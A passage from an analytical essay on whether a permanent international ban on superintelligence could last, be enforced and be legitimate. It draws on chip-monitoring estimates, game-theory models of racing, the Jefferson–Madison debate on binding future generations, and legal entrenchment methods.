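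If a ban collapsed, governments might restore it before anyone built a superintelligence. How much time they had would depend on what the ban had left in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them. Their draft agreement keeps both, so a government that broke it might move quickly toward superintelligence.

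### Would the yearly risk rise or fall?

The last two rows of the table show that the trend in risk matters more than the starting point. A ban that starts with a 2% yearly risk that keeps halving is more likely to last a century than one that starts with a 0.2% risk that keeps doubling. A ban has a real chance of being permanent only if the risk keeps falling.

Better technology would increase the risk that a ban fails. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a pause between two rival countries, in which the weaker country starts six months behind. If it cheated at the start while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to notice and respond. But both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the weaker country could catch up in 5.7 months. The countries would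 need more and more monitoring to deter cheating, and after about 19 months the monitoring would cost more than they gained from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to about 32 months.

Gan's figures are illustrative and depend on guesses about how much each country values safety and power. They also assume that companies keep adding chips rapidly. If the draft agreement's council capped chip production and total computing power stayed constant, the time needed to catch up in Gan's model would not shrink, though secret improvements in algorithms could still shorten it. The model is therefore a better argument for limiting chips during a ban than for expecting any ban to fail within two years.

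Habit and lost interest would lower the risk of the ban ending. Companies that wanted to build superintelligence would close or find other business, and investors would move their money elsewhere. Officials whose careers depended on the ban would defend it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month halt for its older nuclear reactors, which became part of a plan that closed all its reactors by 2023.

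The risk of a ban collapsing might fall for a few decades as the AI industry disappeared, then rise as computing became cheap and people forgot the original fears. If so, a ban that had lasted 30 years could look much more secure than it was.

### Would a lasting ban need a police state?

In 2023, people worried about AI's long-term risks debated online whether to pause its development. Nora Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny too much. Matthew Barnett made a similar argument about an indefinite halt. He compared the problem to tax havens, which survive because each one profits by undercutting everyone else. A country that built advanced AI while others held back, he argued, might become far richer than any tax haven. As training got cheaper, small groups could build it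 too, so he concluded that a halt lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, although he called this uncertain.

Barnett drew on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes its claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". *Civilizational vulnerabilities* explains that part of this condition is that no state can watch its people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a crime that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To show what full protection might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones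 that computers and officials monitor.

Opponents of this argument reply that governments have stopped whole industries with ordinary regulation. In 1973, American officials expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but the share has stayed at about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor begun after 1978 started operating until 2023. The United States did not become a tyranny, and the rest of its economy kept growing. *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of the debate, compares this with housing in California. He suggests that people a century ago would have thought only an extremely competent police state could stop people from building homes, yet California has blocked most new building.

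These examples show that a democracy can suppress a profitable activity for decades, but nobody can build a reactor or an apartment block in secret. American regulators also didn't need to stop reactors in China, whereas a ban on superintelligence fails if even one country breaks it. The two sides disagree less about the next 50 years than they seem to, since Barnett has allowed that existing institutions might manage a halt of that length. He doubts that they could manage one of 1,000 years. A police state might not manage it either, because it too would stop enforcing the ban if its leaders no longer believed in it.

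Yudkowsky and Soares think most countries would need little forcing to comply with a ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that people who expect cheating are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A leader who understood that building superintelligence was suicide would want to join the treaty and help enforce it. They note that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has never used them. For leaders who remain unconvinced, they want monitoring and, if necessary, military force. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent.

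This answers the comparison with tax havens, since no tax haven expects its policy to kill its citizens. But leaders would have to stay convinced for generations that building superintelligence is suicide, without ever seeing the danger, and a government that thought it had solved alignment would no longer believe this. Even governments that all feared superintelligence would still need inspectors to find out whether a rival was cheating.

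Scher and colleagues accept that people could abuse their system of tracked researchers and centralised chips, and propose keeping each official power narrow and its use open to scrutiny. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to people who mainly fear tyranny, but it assumes that a superintelligence would obey someone.

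### How small could a dangerous project become?

The dispute over a police state depends mostly on how many people could build a superintelligence if nobody stopped them. The table shows how the draft's methods work for clusters of different sizes, with a run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP as the example of a forbidden run. The costs are in 2025 prices and cover only the chips.

| H100 chips | Cost | Time to train with 10^24 FLOP | When officials expect to have registered such clusters | Do satellites help? |
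|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3 billion | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | $300 million | 28 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 1,000 | $30 million | 12 days | Day 10 | A little |
| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | Second year | No |
| 1 | $31,000 | 32 years | Never | No |

The schedule is already looser than the draft's own text, which gives governments 120 days to bring in every cluster above 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous projects shrink, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and leave fewer records. Even now, Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and has identified the buildings that house about 15%. Governments could do better, since Epoch AI used public sources and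 looked only for large sites, but 100 chips are a tiny fraction of those unaccounted for.

Monitoring known chips does not get harder in the same way, because inspectors can cut the power to a declared facility however little computing a dangerous project needs. But as projects need less computing, more people would be able to break the ban. Suppose each group able to build a superintelligence has a one-in-a-million chance each year of trying and succeeding before anyone stops it. With 20 such groups, the yearly risk is 0.002%, which is negligible compared with the risk of war or withdrawal from the ban. With 20,000 groups it is about 2%, and with a million it is about 63%. Governments would have to cut each group's chance to about one in 500 million to bring the yearly risk from a million groups down to 0.2%.

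As long as a dangerous project needs thousands of chips, governments can enforce a ban much as they enforce nuclear safeguards, by sending inspectors to a limited number of sites. If it needs only a hundred, they would have to search ordinary offices and warehouses and watch many more researchers. If a home computer is enough, Barnett is probably right that only a police state could enforce the ban, and even a police state might fail. How long it takes to reach that point depends on whether the limits on chips and research hold.

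Alexander doubts that governments would go that far. In *Pause For Thought*, he argues that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and he thinks it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expects them to change their minds once the ban interferes with their laptops and gaming computers. He could imagine a complete halt delaying superintelligence by a few decades. If he is right, superintelligence would become too cheap to ban long before enforcement led to tyranny.

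## Is superintelligence inevitable in the long run?

Many people think a permanent ban is pointless because they believe superintelligence is inevitable. Some think people eventually build whatever is possible. Others think competition forces companies and countries to build superintelligence. Still others think a ban would stop only those who obey it, leaving superintelligence to the worst actor.

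If people eventually build everything possible, a ban can only delay superintelligence. If competition forces everyone to build it, governments will refuse to sign a ban or will soon abandon it. The claim about the worst actor implies that even a short ban could do more harm than good.

### Will someone always build what is possible?

Different people often invent the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that inventions don't depend on any one person's choices. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). According to a passage quoted by the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once people had railways and electric motors.

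Matthew Barnett, who had argued that a lasting halt would probably need a police state, applies this reasoning to AI with his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They point out that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and tax officials.

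These examples suggest that no single inventor is essential, but they are weaker evidence that a ban must fail. They leave out everything that people could have built but didn't, and most of the inventors faced no law against trying. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers concentrate on the problem. A ban tries to prevent those conditions by keeping researchers off the problem and restricting their tools.

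The timing can also vary widely. People in Europe and Asia had been smelting iron for more than 2,000 years when Cortés reached Mexico, but the Aztecs had not begun. Even a valuable discovery can go unused for years. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

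### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a more careful claim, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He expects general progress to make neglected technologies easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches the same capability by another route.

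The conjecture is about capabilities, so people may still have some choice over which machines provide them. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the success of electric refrigerators over gas ones to the influence of the electricity industry. But households would have had refrigeration either way. Similarly, a law that stopped large training runs might not stop people from scanning a human brain in fine detail and simulating it on a computer. Bostrom thinks such a simulation could be copied within minutes and perhaps run thousands of times faster than a brain. A ban that defined superintelligence by what it can do might cover this, but inspectors would have to monitor another field of research.

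Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continued. Advocates of a permanent ban who want to keep narrow AI and the rest of science are trying to create an exception of the second kind. Bostrom gives reasons to think such exceptions are rare but does not prove them impossible.

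He also explains that a permanent renunciation would require enough people to want it, no country or underground group to continue the work, and nobody to reverse the decision for tens of thousands of years. The methods used to achieve this, such as total surveillance, might themselves transform human life. That would defeat the purpose for people who want a ban to preserve life as it is, but perhaps not for those who only want to prevent extinction.

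Bostrom adds that people can gain a capability without using it. They might learn how to build a superintelligence and still choose not to. But if building one had become easy by then, the ban would depend almost entirely on that choice.

### Does competition force everyone to build it?

Barnett and his co-founders accept that society has held back some technologies, but they think those were easy to give up. Countries without nuclear power could burn coal or gas, and human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think the real test is a technology like nuclear weapons, which quickly provide an overwhelming advantage and have no substitute. They expect AI that can do every job to be like this, and they think any country that refused it would fall far behind.

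This is the strongest argument from competition, but several of the essay's examples give it less support than it needs. The American government's restrictions on encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years, but anyone could copy encryption software over the internet. Nuclear weapons did spread, but most countries able to build them have not done so. The essay is also about replacing human workers, which might not require superintelligence. A country could automate many jobs and still obey a ban, although automating AI research would bring it much closer to breaking one.

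The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that over a few years, a company or a country can often choose what to build, but that over centuries and across many rival societies, military and economic competition reduces the choice. This happens because societies that adopt useful technologies conquer the others, outgrow them or get copied. Japan could neglect its guns during a long peace, but not after American warships arrived.

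On this account, competition favours a technology only if it makes its owners stronger, and a superintelligence that killed its builders would not do that. Leaders who wrongly expected to control one might still build it, and natural selection among countries cannot weed out that mistake if making it once kills everyone. An agreement between the leading powers could also weaken the competitive pressure to build one, as long as they trusted each other to keep it.

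Grace uses a simple game between two players, A and B, to show how the incentives change with the danger. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In a disaster, both lose ten units, and anyone who built still gives up the one unit. The table gives the average result for A.

| What the players do | No risk of disaster | 50% risk if anyone builds | Certain disaster if anyone builds |
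|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

If there is no risk of disaster, player A does better by building superintelligence whether or not player B does, which is an ordinary arms race. If disaster is certain, A does better by not building it, whatever B does. At a 50% risk, A does best by doing the same as B, so both players would prefer a halt if each could be sure the other had stopped.

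The same payoffs show where these situations begin and end. If p is the risk of disaster, A gains from building alone when

9(1 − p) − 11p > 0,

which is true when p is below 45%. If B is going to build anyway, A does better by building too whenever p is below 90%. So A should copy B at any risk between 45% and 90%.

Grace says she made up the numbers, and that human extinction would be more than ten times as bad as the cost of building. If a disaster were 100 times as bad as losing the race, A would gain from building alone only when the risk was below about 1%. The upper limit would stay at 90%, because A can't prevent a disaster that B causes. Two governments that put the risk at 5% could therefore both prefer a halt, if they could check on each other. But a government that put it at 0.1% would still want to build, and the more countries are involved, the more likely it is that at least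 one is this optimistic.

Grace also tried a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, an unaligned system has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival spends nothing on safety. The careful player still does best by working entirely on safety and giving up any chance of winning, because half of that work also makes the rival's system safer. Grace thinks her models are probably not very good, and other plausible numbers can favour racing. Still, the models show that a rival's decision to race isn't always a good reason to race too.

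### Would a ban leave it to the worst actor?

A ban would affect careful, law-abiding developers most. If they stopped, a reckless company or a dictatorship might build superintelligence first, with worse precautions and worse aims. In American politics, the usual version of this argument is that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replied in Common Dreams that China is worried about extinction too, and that it is too early to give up on an international agreement.

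The objection is much stronger against a ban in one country than against a global one. An American law such as the Sanders-Casar bill would not by itself stop Chinese companies. Under an international agreement, a violator would need a great deal of money and advanced chips, which depend on a handful of suppliers. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. For now, only rich companies and powerful states can afford such a project, and other governments can watch both, although cheaper computing would make monitoring harder.

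It also matters how much the outcome depends on who builds the system. If nobody can control a superintelligence, good intentions won't help, and Grace thinks the values of the people who switch it on would matter very little. If careful developers are safer, banning them could increase the risk by leaving a reckless developer to build it instead. Suppose that without a ban, a careful developer would certainly build a superintelligence, with a 20% risk of disaster. With a ban, a reckless developer might build one illegally, with a 60% risk. The ban then reduces the total risk only if the reckless developer has less than a one-in-three chance of succeeding. Strict enforcement could keep the chance that low, but a ban that was easy to evade would not.

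### Can people make it inevitable by believing that it is?

In Grace's game, a player who expects the other to build often has a good reason to build too. If both expect this, both may build, even though both would have preferred to stop. Their belief that superintelligence is inevitable would then have helped make it so. The same can happen among engineers who join an AI company because they think others would do the work anyway. Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it, and they end their essay by advertising jobs for software engineers.

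*Prophets of Inevitability* points out that people who predict the future of technology can earn lecture fees and book contracts from it. This financial interest does not make them wrong, but it is a reason to check their arguments carefully. By contrast, *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* calls inevitability "a choice, not a physical law". That claim is too strong if some countries see almost no danger and a huge advantage in superintelligence, because they would then want to build it regardless of what they expected others to do.

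In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. His essay on X began "Superintelligence is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He warned that people could hardly expect to control an AI that improved itself without limits. He also criticised what he called lazy thinking in the industry, which treats superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left to solve. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable" and that leaders matter more than ever, as ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports.

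Wang wanted to avoid a "handover" of society to AI, but he did not call for a ban. He thought the industry could build technology that gave people more power over their lives. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, pointed out to his followers that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* also notes that Wang did not say whether Meta was on the "default path" he wanted the industry to leave. Wang's essay is therefore better evidence that a few leaders have a choice than that any of them intends to stop.

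### If somebody will build it eventually

The evidence makes it likely that somebody will build a superintelligence if science continues for long enough, but it doesn't show that this must happen within 50 or 200 years. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that bans can delay a technology. Grace thinks people probably can't avoid AGI forever, but she objects to treating a temporary delay as worthless. Even one or two years would give researchers more time, and political relations or public opinion might change enough to allow a longer halt.

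The value of a delay depends largely on what people do with it, as in Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence. If the risk of disaster starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 2% of its current level each year, it falls to about 18% after 50 years. Without the research it stays at 50%, although people would have lived 50 more years before facing it. The risk might rise if chips kept improving during the ban, because whoever broke the ban could suddenly use far more computing power than anyone has now.

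If superintelligence is inevitable, a permanent ban cannot prevent it forever, but the ban may still be good policy. Legislators have good reasons to keep laws against theft, even though those laws have never ended theft. Similarly, a ban with no end date could be worth having if it delayed superintelligence by 80 years.

If superintelligence is inevitable, a permanent ban is less attractive than a conditional one. Under a permanent ban, whoever builds it will be breaking the law, unless legislators repeal the ban in time. A conditional ban would let a careful developer build it first, once there was good evidence of safety. Legislators could also prepare for superintelligence under a permanent ban, by funding safety research and keeping the option of repeal, but they would have to justify spending money to prepare for something they had promised would never happen.

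## By what right could one generation forbid superintelligence to later ones?

Legislators who permanently ban superintelligence are deciding for people who haven't been born. If a ban passed in 2027 lasted a century, almost nobody living under it at the end would have had a say in it. Someone can therefore think superintelligence is far too dangerous to build today and still object to a permanent ban, because people today may have no authority over later generations.

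### Jefferson's 19 years

The best-known version of this objection is in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, in which Jefferson wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use property and keep what it produces, as long as the property itself survives. Jefferson argued that the dead have no rights over the earth, so they cannot impose debts or laws on the living.

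He then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. Using the French naturalist Buffon's table of ages at death, he estimated that half of the people over 21 at any given time would die within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Most of the adults who could have agreed to a law would be dead by then, so he concluded that every law expires after 19 years and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". People live longer now. If everyone lived to 80, half of all adults would die within about 30 years, so by his reasoning a ban passed in 2027 would lose its authority in about 2057.

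Jefferson expected the reply that later people can repeal any law they dislike. He answered that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent", because majorities often fail to get their way: representation is unequal, factions take over legislatures, and bribes and private interests corrupt them. Opponents of a law that expires by itself don't have to overcome these obstacles. His answer is a problem for supporters of a ban on superintelligence, who often defend it by saying that later legislators could repeal it.

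Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, in February 1790, that the idea was a great one but would not work in practice. If the laws of property lapsed every 19 years, people would fight over what should replace them, and property would lose value as the date approached. He also noticed that the obstacles that keep a majority from repealing a bad law would keep it from renewing a good one. This is a serious danger for a ban on superintelligence that needs renewal, since a faction that delayed the renewal for a year might give a company enough time to build a superintelligence.

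Madison also thought some burdens are fair to pass on. If a country borrows money to repel an invasion, people not yet born benefit too, because they would otherwise live under the conqueror. His test was whether the burdens the dead leave behind exceed the benefits. Pessimists can defend a ban this way, since later people would inherit both the restriction and a world that humans still controlled. But if alignment turned out to be easy, they would have inherited a restriction they didn't need.

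Finally, Madison argued that people tacitly accept the laws they don't oppose, because otherwise everyone who came of age would have to approve every existing law. He still wanted Congress to treat Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb on the living generation", but he had little hope that it would.

That limit applies to the companies too. Someone with a usufruct may use the property but not destroy it, and Jefferson objected to one generation consuming what the land would yield to later ones. A generation that lost control of a superintelligence might leave its successors nothing to govern. His principle therefore counts against a permanent ban, but at least as strongly against building a superintelligence that nobody can control.

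### Ulysses and his crew

One defence of long-lasting laws is that a society can bind itself, as a person can. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Spinoza compared this to kings who instruct their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. The political theorist Jon Elster developed the idea in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and quoted Spinoza's passage in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). A ban on superintelligence seems to fit the idea well, because people would bind themselves now in case a company later tempted them with cures and wealth.

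But Elster came to doubt that constitutions work like this. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Elster (2000) credits the change to his mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the ears of his rowers. Most supporters of a ban don't want to build a superintelligence themselves, so they too would mainly be binding other people. After a century, everyone under the ban would, like the rowers, be bound by someone else's decision.

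In the essay *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the earlier or the later Ulysses. In the story the choice is easy, because the earlier Ulysses has been warned about the Sirens and the later one is under their spell. With superintelligence, though, the later generation will probably know more than the earlier one. If people in 2090 wanted to lift the ban, it might be because a company had misled them or because they had solved alignment, and a law that can never change would stop them in either case.

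In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, Holmes (1988) asks how a constitution can rest on the consent of the governed if it limits what later people may consent to. Part of his answer is that one generation can restrict the next to protect the choices of a third. For example, a constitution might stop people from selling their descendants into slavery. On this view, people in 2027 could forbid people in 2060 from building a superintelligence so that people in 2100 would still have a choice. This is a better defence of a ban than the argument that a society may bind itself, because a ban also restricts later generations. But it supports the ban only if people in 2100 can choose, and a permanent ban is meant to deny them that choice.

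### Can later people really undo a ban?

Supporters of a ban have a strong reply to Jefferson: either decision binds later people, but building superintelligence binds them more. They can repeal a mistaken ban and build superintelligence then, but if a system already built escapes human control, they cannot undo it, and there may be no later people at all.

Countries have recovered from mistaken restrictions on technology. From 1865, British law required someone to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament dropped the rule in 1896, and Britain soon had a car industry. A ban on superintelligence might be harder to reverse because it would probably restrict research as well. The people who understood the technology would retire, and their successors might need decades to relearn it. If the ban also stopped safety research, later legislators could repeal it but would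 have little evidence about whether they should.

The enforcers might also become too powerful to remove. Bostrom warns that the apparatus for enforcing a halt could push the world towards totalitarian rule, which would leave later people unable to repeal anything. He also thinks a halt is more likely to become permanent if a mass movement has stigmatised the idea of superintelligence than if officials adopted the halt for practical reasons. A taboo, a strong inspectorate and the loss of expertise would all help a ban last, but they would also make it harder for its supporters to claim that later people could easily undo it.

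A ban could outlast its reasons even if every generation meant it to be temporary. Bostrom points out that the people in charge may usually be neither very old nor very ill, so it is in their interest to wait a few decades. By then, new people are in charge, and they have their own reasons to wait.

Repeal would also come too late for people who died under the ban, and nobody could compensate them. At today's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people would die if the ban lasted 20 years longer than necessary. Nobody knows how many of them a safe superintelligence could have saved. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so much of the harm from a long ban would fall on them. But they would die with everyone else if the launch went wrong. In a discussion of his paper, Bostrom suggests that a view based only on the interests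 of existing people might be one of several ethical theories represented in an imagined "moral parliament".

Wrongly banning superintelligence is a less serious mistake than wrongly allowing it, because a society can recover from an unnecessary ban, while nobody could recover from the disaster that pessimists fear. The difference is smaller than it first appears, since many people would not live to see the recovery. It supports a ban that later people can lift with reasonable effort, and each obstacle to lifting the ban weakens the argument.

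### How law makes rules hard to change

Lawyers call a rule entrenched if it is harder to change than an ordinary statute, which the next legislature can simply repeal.

The most common method of entrenchment is to require a supermajority. An amendment to the US Constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 of the 50 states. Any 13 states can therefore block a change, and the 13 smallest hold less than 5% of the population. If Americans put a ban on superintelligence into the Constitution, a small minority might keep it there for generations. But entrenchment does not always last. The states ratified a constitutional ban on alcohol in 1919, and the country repealed it in 1933.

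A few constitutions go further and make some rules unamendable. Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law, which West Germany adopted in 1949 as its constitution, forbids any amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states. Its drafters remembered how Hitler had used legal procedures to dismantle the previous constitution. But Article 146 allows the German people to replace the Basic Law with a new constitution, and scholars disagree about whether a new one could abandon those principles.

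Article 79(3) is easier to justify than most unamendable rules because it protects the ability of later Germans to govern themselves. Pessimists could say the same about a ban on superintelligence, since people who have lost control of their world can't govern it. If somebody showed that humans could reliably overrule a superintelligence, that justification would no longer hold, but the unamendable clause would remain. Lawmakers have also tried to use such clauses for terrible purposes. In March 1861, just before the Civil War, Congress approved an amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it.

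A treaty cannot bind later generations permanently, because its members can end it if they all agree. The closest thing international law has to a permanent ban is a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of genocide, which overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. If governments came to see the ban on superintelligence in the same way, two countries could not lawfully agree to build it together. Even then, a later peremptory norm could replace the ban.

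A sunset clause is the opposite of entrenchment, because it ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Jefferson wanted roughly this for all laws. In 1994, Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in 2004, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it, so Madison was right to worry about renewals. But Britain has kept an army for centuries even though Parliament has to renew its legal basis regularly. Renewal is safe enough when almost everyone with power wants the law to continue, but rich companies might want a ban on superintelligence to end.

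Lawmakers can also schedule a review and leave the rule in force in the meantime. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would convene all its members every three years for a review conference, where governments could ask whether the reasons for the ban still held. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting it, including a field of alignment research with a record of success over many years, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. Ordinary members could recommend amendments, but the council led by the United States and China could ignore them.

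The table compares these methods with another that Sweden uses to change its constitution, in which parliament must approve the same change twice, with a general election in between.

| Method | If nobody acts | Who could frustrate a later majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statute | The ban continues | Anyone able to delay a repeal bill |
| Supermajority | The ban continues | A minority that wants to keep the ban |
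| Unamendable clause | The ban continues | Courts, until people replace the constitution |
| Sunset clause | The ban ends | A minority that blocks renewal |
| Scheduled review | The ban continues | Whoever controls the decision after the review |
| Two votes with an election between them | The ban continues | Nobody, if the majority lasts through the election |

A sunset clause gives later people the most freedom but carries the greatest risk, because somebody might build superintelligence as soon as the law lapsed. An unamendable clause lowers that risk but disregards what later people have learned. The Swedish method is a reasonable compromise because it would prevent a brief wave of enthusiasm from ending the ban without letting a minority keep it forever. A country could also require its parliament to vote on the ban every 30 years, with the ban continuing unless a majority voted to lift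 it. This would answer part of Jefferson's complaint, because supporters of repeal would no longer have to fight for a vote.

### Who would have to agree now?

Later generations can't consent yet, so only living people can give or refuse permission. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver at least asked them, whereas AI companies have not asked most of the people whose lives they might be risking.

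The example also shows a weakness in Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery. A patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, but a launch would risk everyone's life, including those of people who had refused. Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that people would accept the gamble if they understood their own interests. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a version that would take a 95% risk of killing everyone to offer people very long lives.

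Companies could reply that people have tacitly assented, because elected governments allow their work and hundreds of millions of people choose to use their products. But Madison inferred assent only where "no positive dissent appears", and many people have objected to superintelligence in open letters and polls. Using a chatbot is also weak evidence that someone accepts a risk of extinction. And even if American voters did accept the risk, they could not accept it for people in Kenya or Brazil.

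*The Right to AI* (2025) applies the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have some input into it to systems that influence loans and university admissions. The case for such input is much stronger for a system that might kill everyone. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that those who want to build AGI must show that the risks are manageable, but that this does not mean governments should prohibit it. If companies lack a public mandate, they should stop until they get one, but a permanent ban would prevent even a well-informed future majority from giving its consent.

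A ban would affect everyone too, so its supporters also need some kind of mandate. They probably need less agreement than the companies do, because stopping someone from endangering strangers is easier to justify than endangering them. But a strict ban would also mean restricting research, monitoring people and withholding possible cures. The two governments with a veto under the draft treaty represent only about a fifth of the world's population. Members could attack data centres in countries that had never joined, which Scher and colleagues justify as self-defence under the United Nations Charter. A country with no AI industry, already at risk from AI built elsewhere, could also be bound by a treaty it didn't help write.

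The 2025 statement requires "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition is lifted but does not specify which public. If every country had to agree, one government could stop the rest of the world from building a superintelligence. If a majority of the world's people were enough, the seven most populous countries could decide for everyone. A fairer rule might require majorities in most countries on every continent. Africa has less than a fifth of the world's people today, but the United Nations expects it to have more than a third by 2100, so an agreement that gave African countries little influence now would look even less legitimate then.

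### Locking in today's values

If later people complained that a ban had made their lives worse, they would face what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A major decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born long after a ban would never have existed without it, and it can't have made them worse off. The same is true of people born after a decision to build a superintelligence, so the problem doesn't favour either side. It also leaves Jefferson's objection mostly intact, because he denied that the dead have any authority over the living, whether or not their laws do harm.

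Present people may also have the wrong values. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill uses "value lock-in" to mean an event that makes one set of values dominate the world for an extremely long time. A generation that accepted slavery might have made it permanent in this way. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should hold a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, to decide what kind of future it wants before doing anything irreversible.

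A ban could give people time for a long reflection, but a permanent ban would settle one of the reflection's main questions before it began. Ord writes that a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe, although a ban on superintelligence alone would be much narrower.

Superintelligence could lock in values much more firmly than any law. MacAskill points out that software doesn't age and can copy its goals exactly, so a superintelligence that obeyed its owners might enforce their values long after they had died. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes extrapolating the wishes of all living people, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because future people would presumably count only as far as living people cared about them. Even if its wishes were idealised, one generation would still have more influence over the future than all the others. Under a ban,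 later people could still change their minds about how to live, and they could change the ban too, if it included a workable way to do so.

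## What could a good future without superintelligence look like?

A permanent ban would deny every later generation whatever superintelligence could have given them, so its supporters need to say what people would have instead. Five proposals describe a future in which AI is powerful but people stay in charge. None was written to defend a permanent ban, and two involve systems so capable that a strict ban might forbid them.

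### Tools and services

Aguirre, who would cap the computation that goes into any AI system, wants companies to build what he calls tool AI. A tool may be strong in one or two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but never in all three. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay Keep The Future Human, gives the example of an auction-bidding bot that acts on its own but does nothing else. Another example is AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go. Companies could also build "oracles", which answer questions on any subject but take no action, and general systems about as capable as people.

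People would make the important decisions themselves. Any system that acted on its own would need a guarantee that gave its probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Economic growth would come mostly from using AI tools more widely. The chapter quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models the size of GPT-4 could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if developers kept refining them and built nothing bigger. Medical researchers would get better tools, but curing every disease would take longer, which the chapter calls "a real cost".

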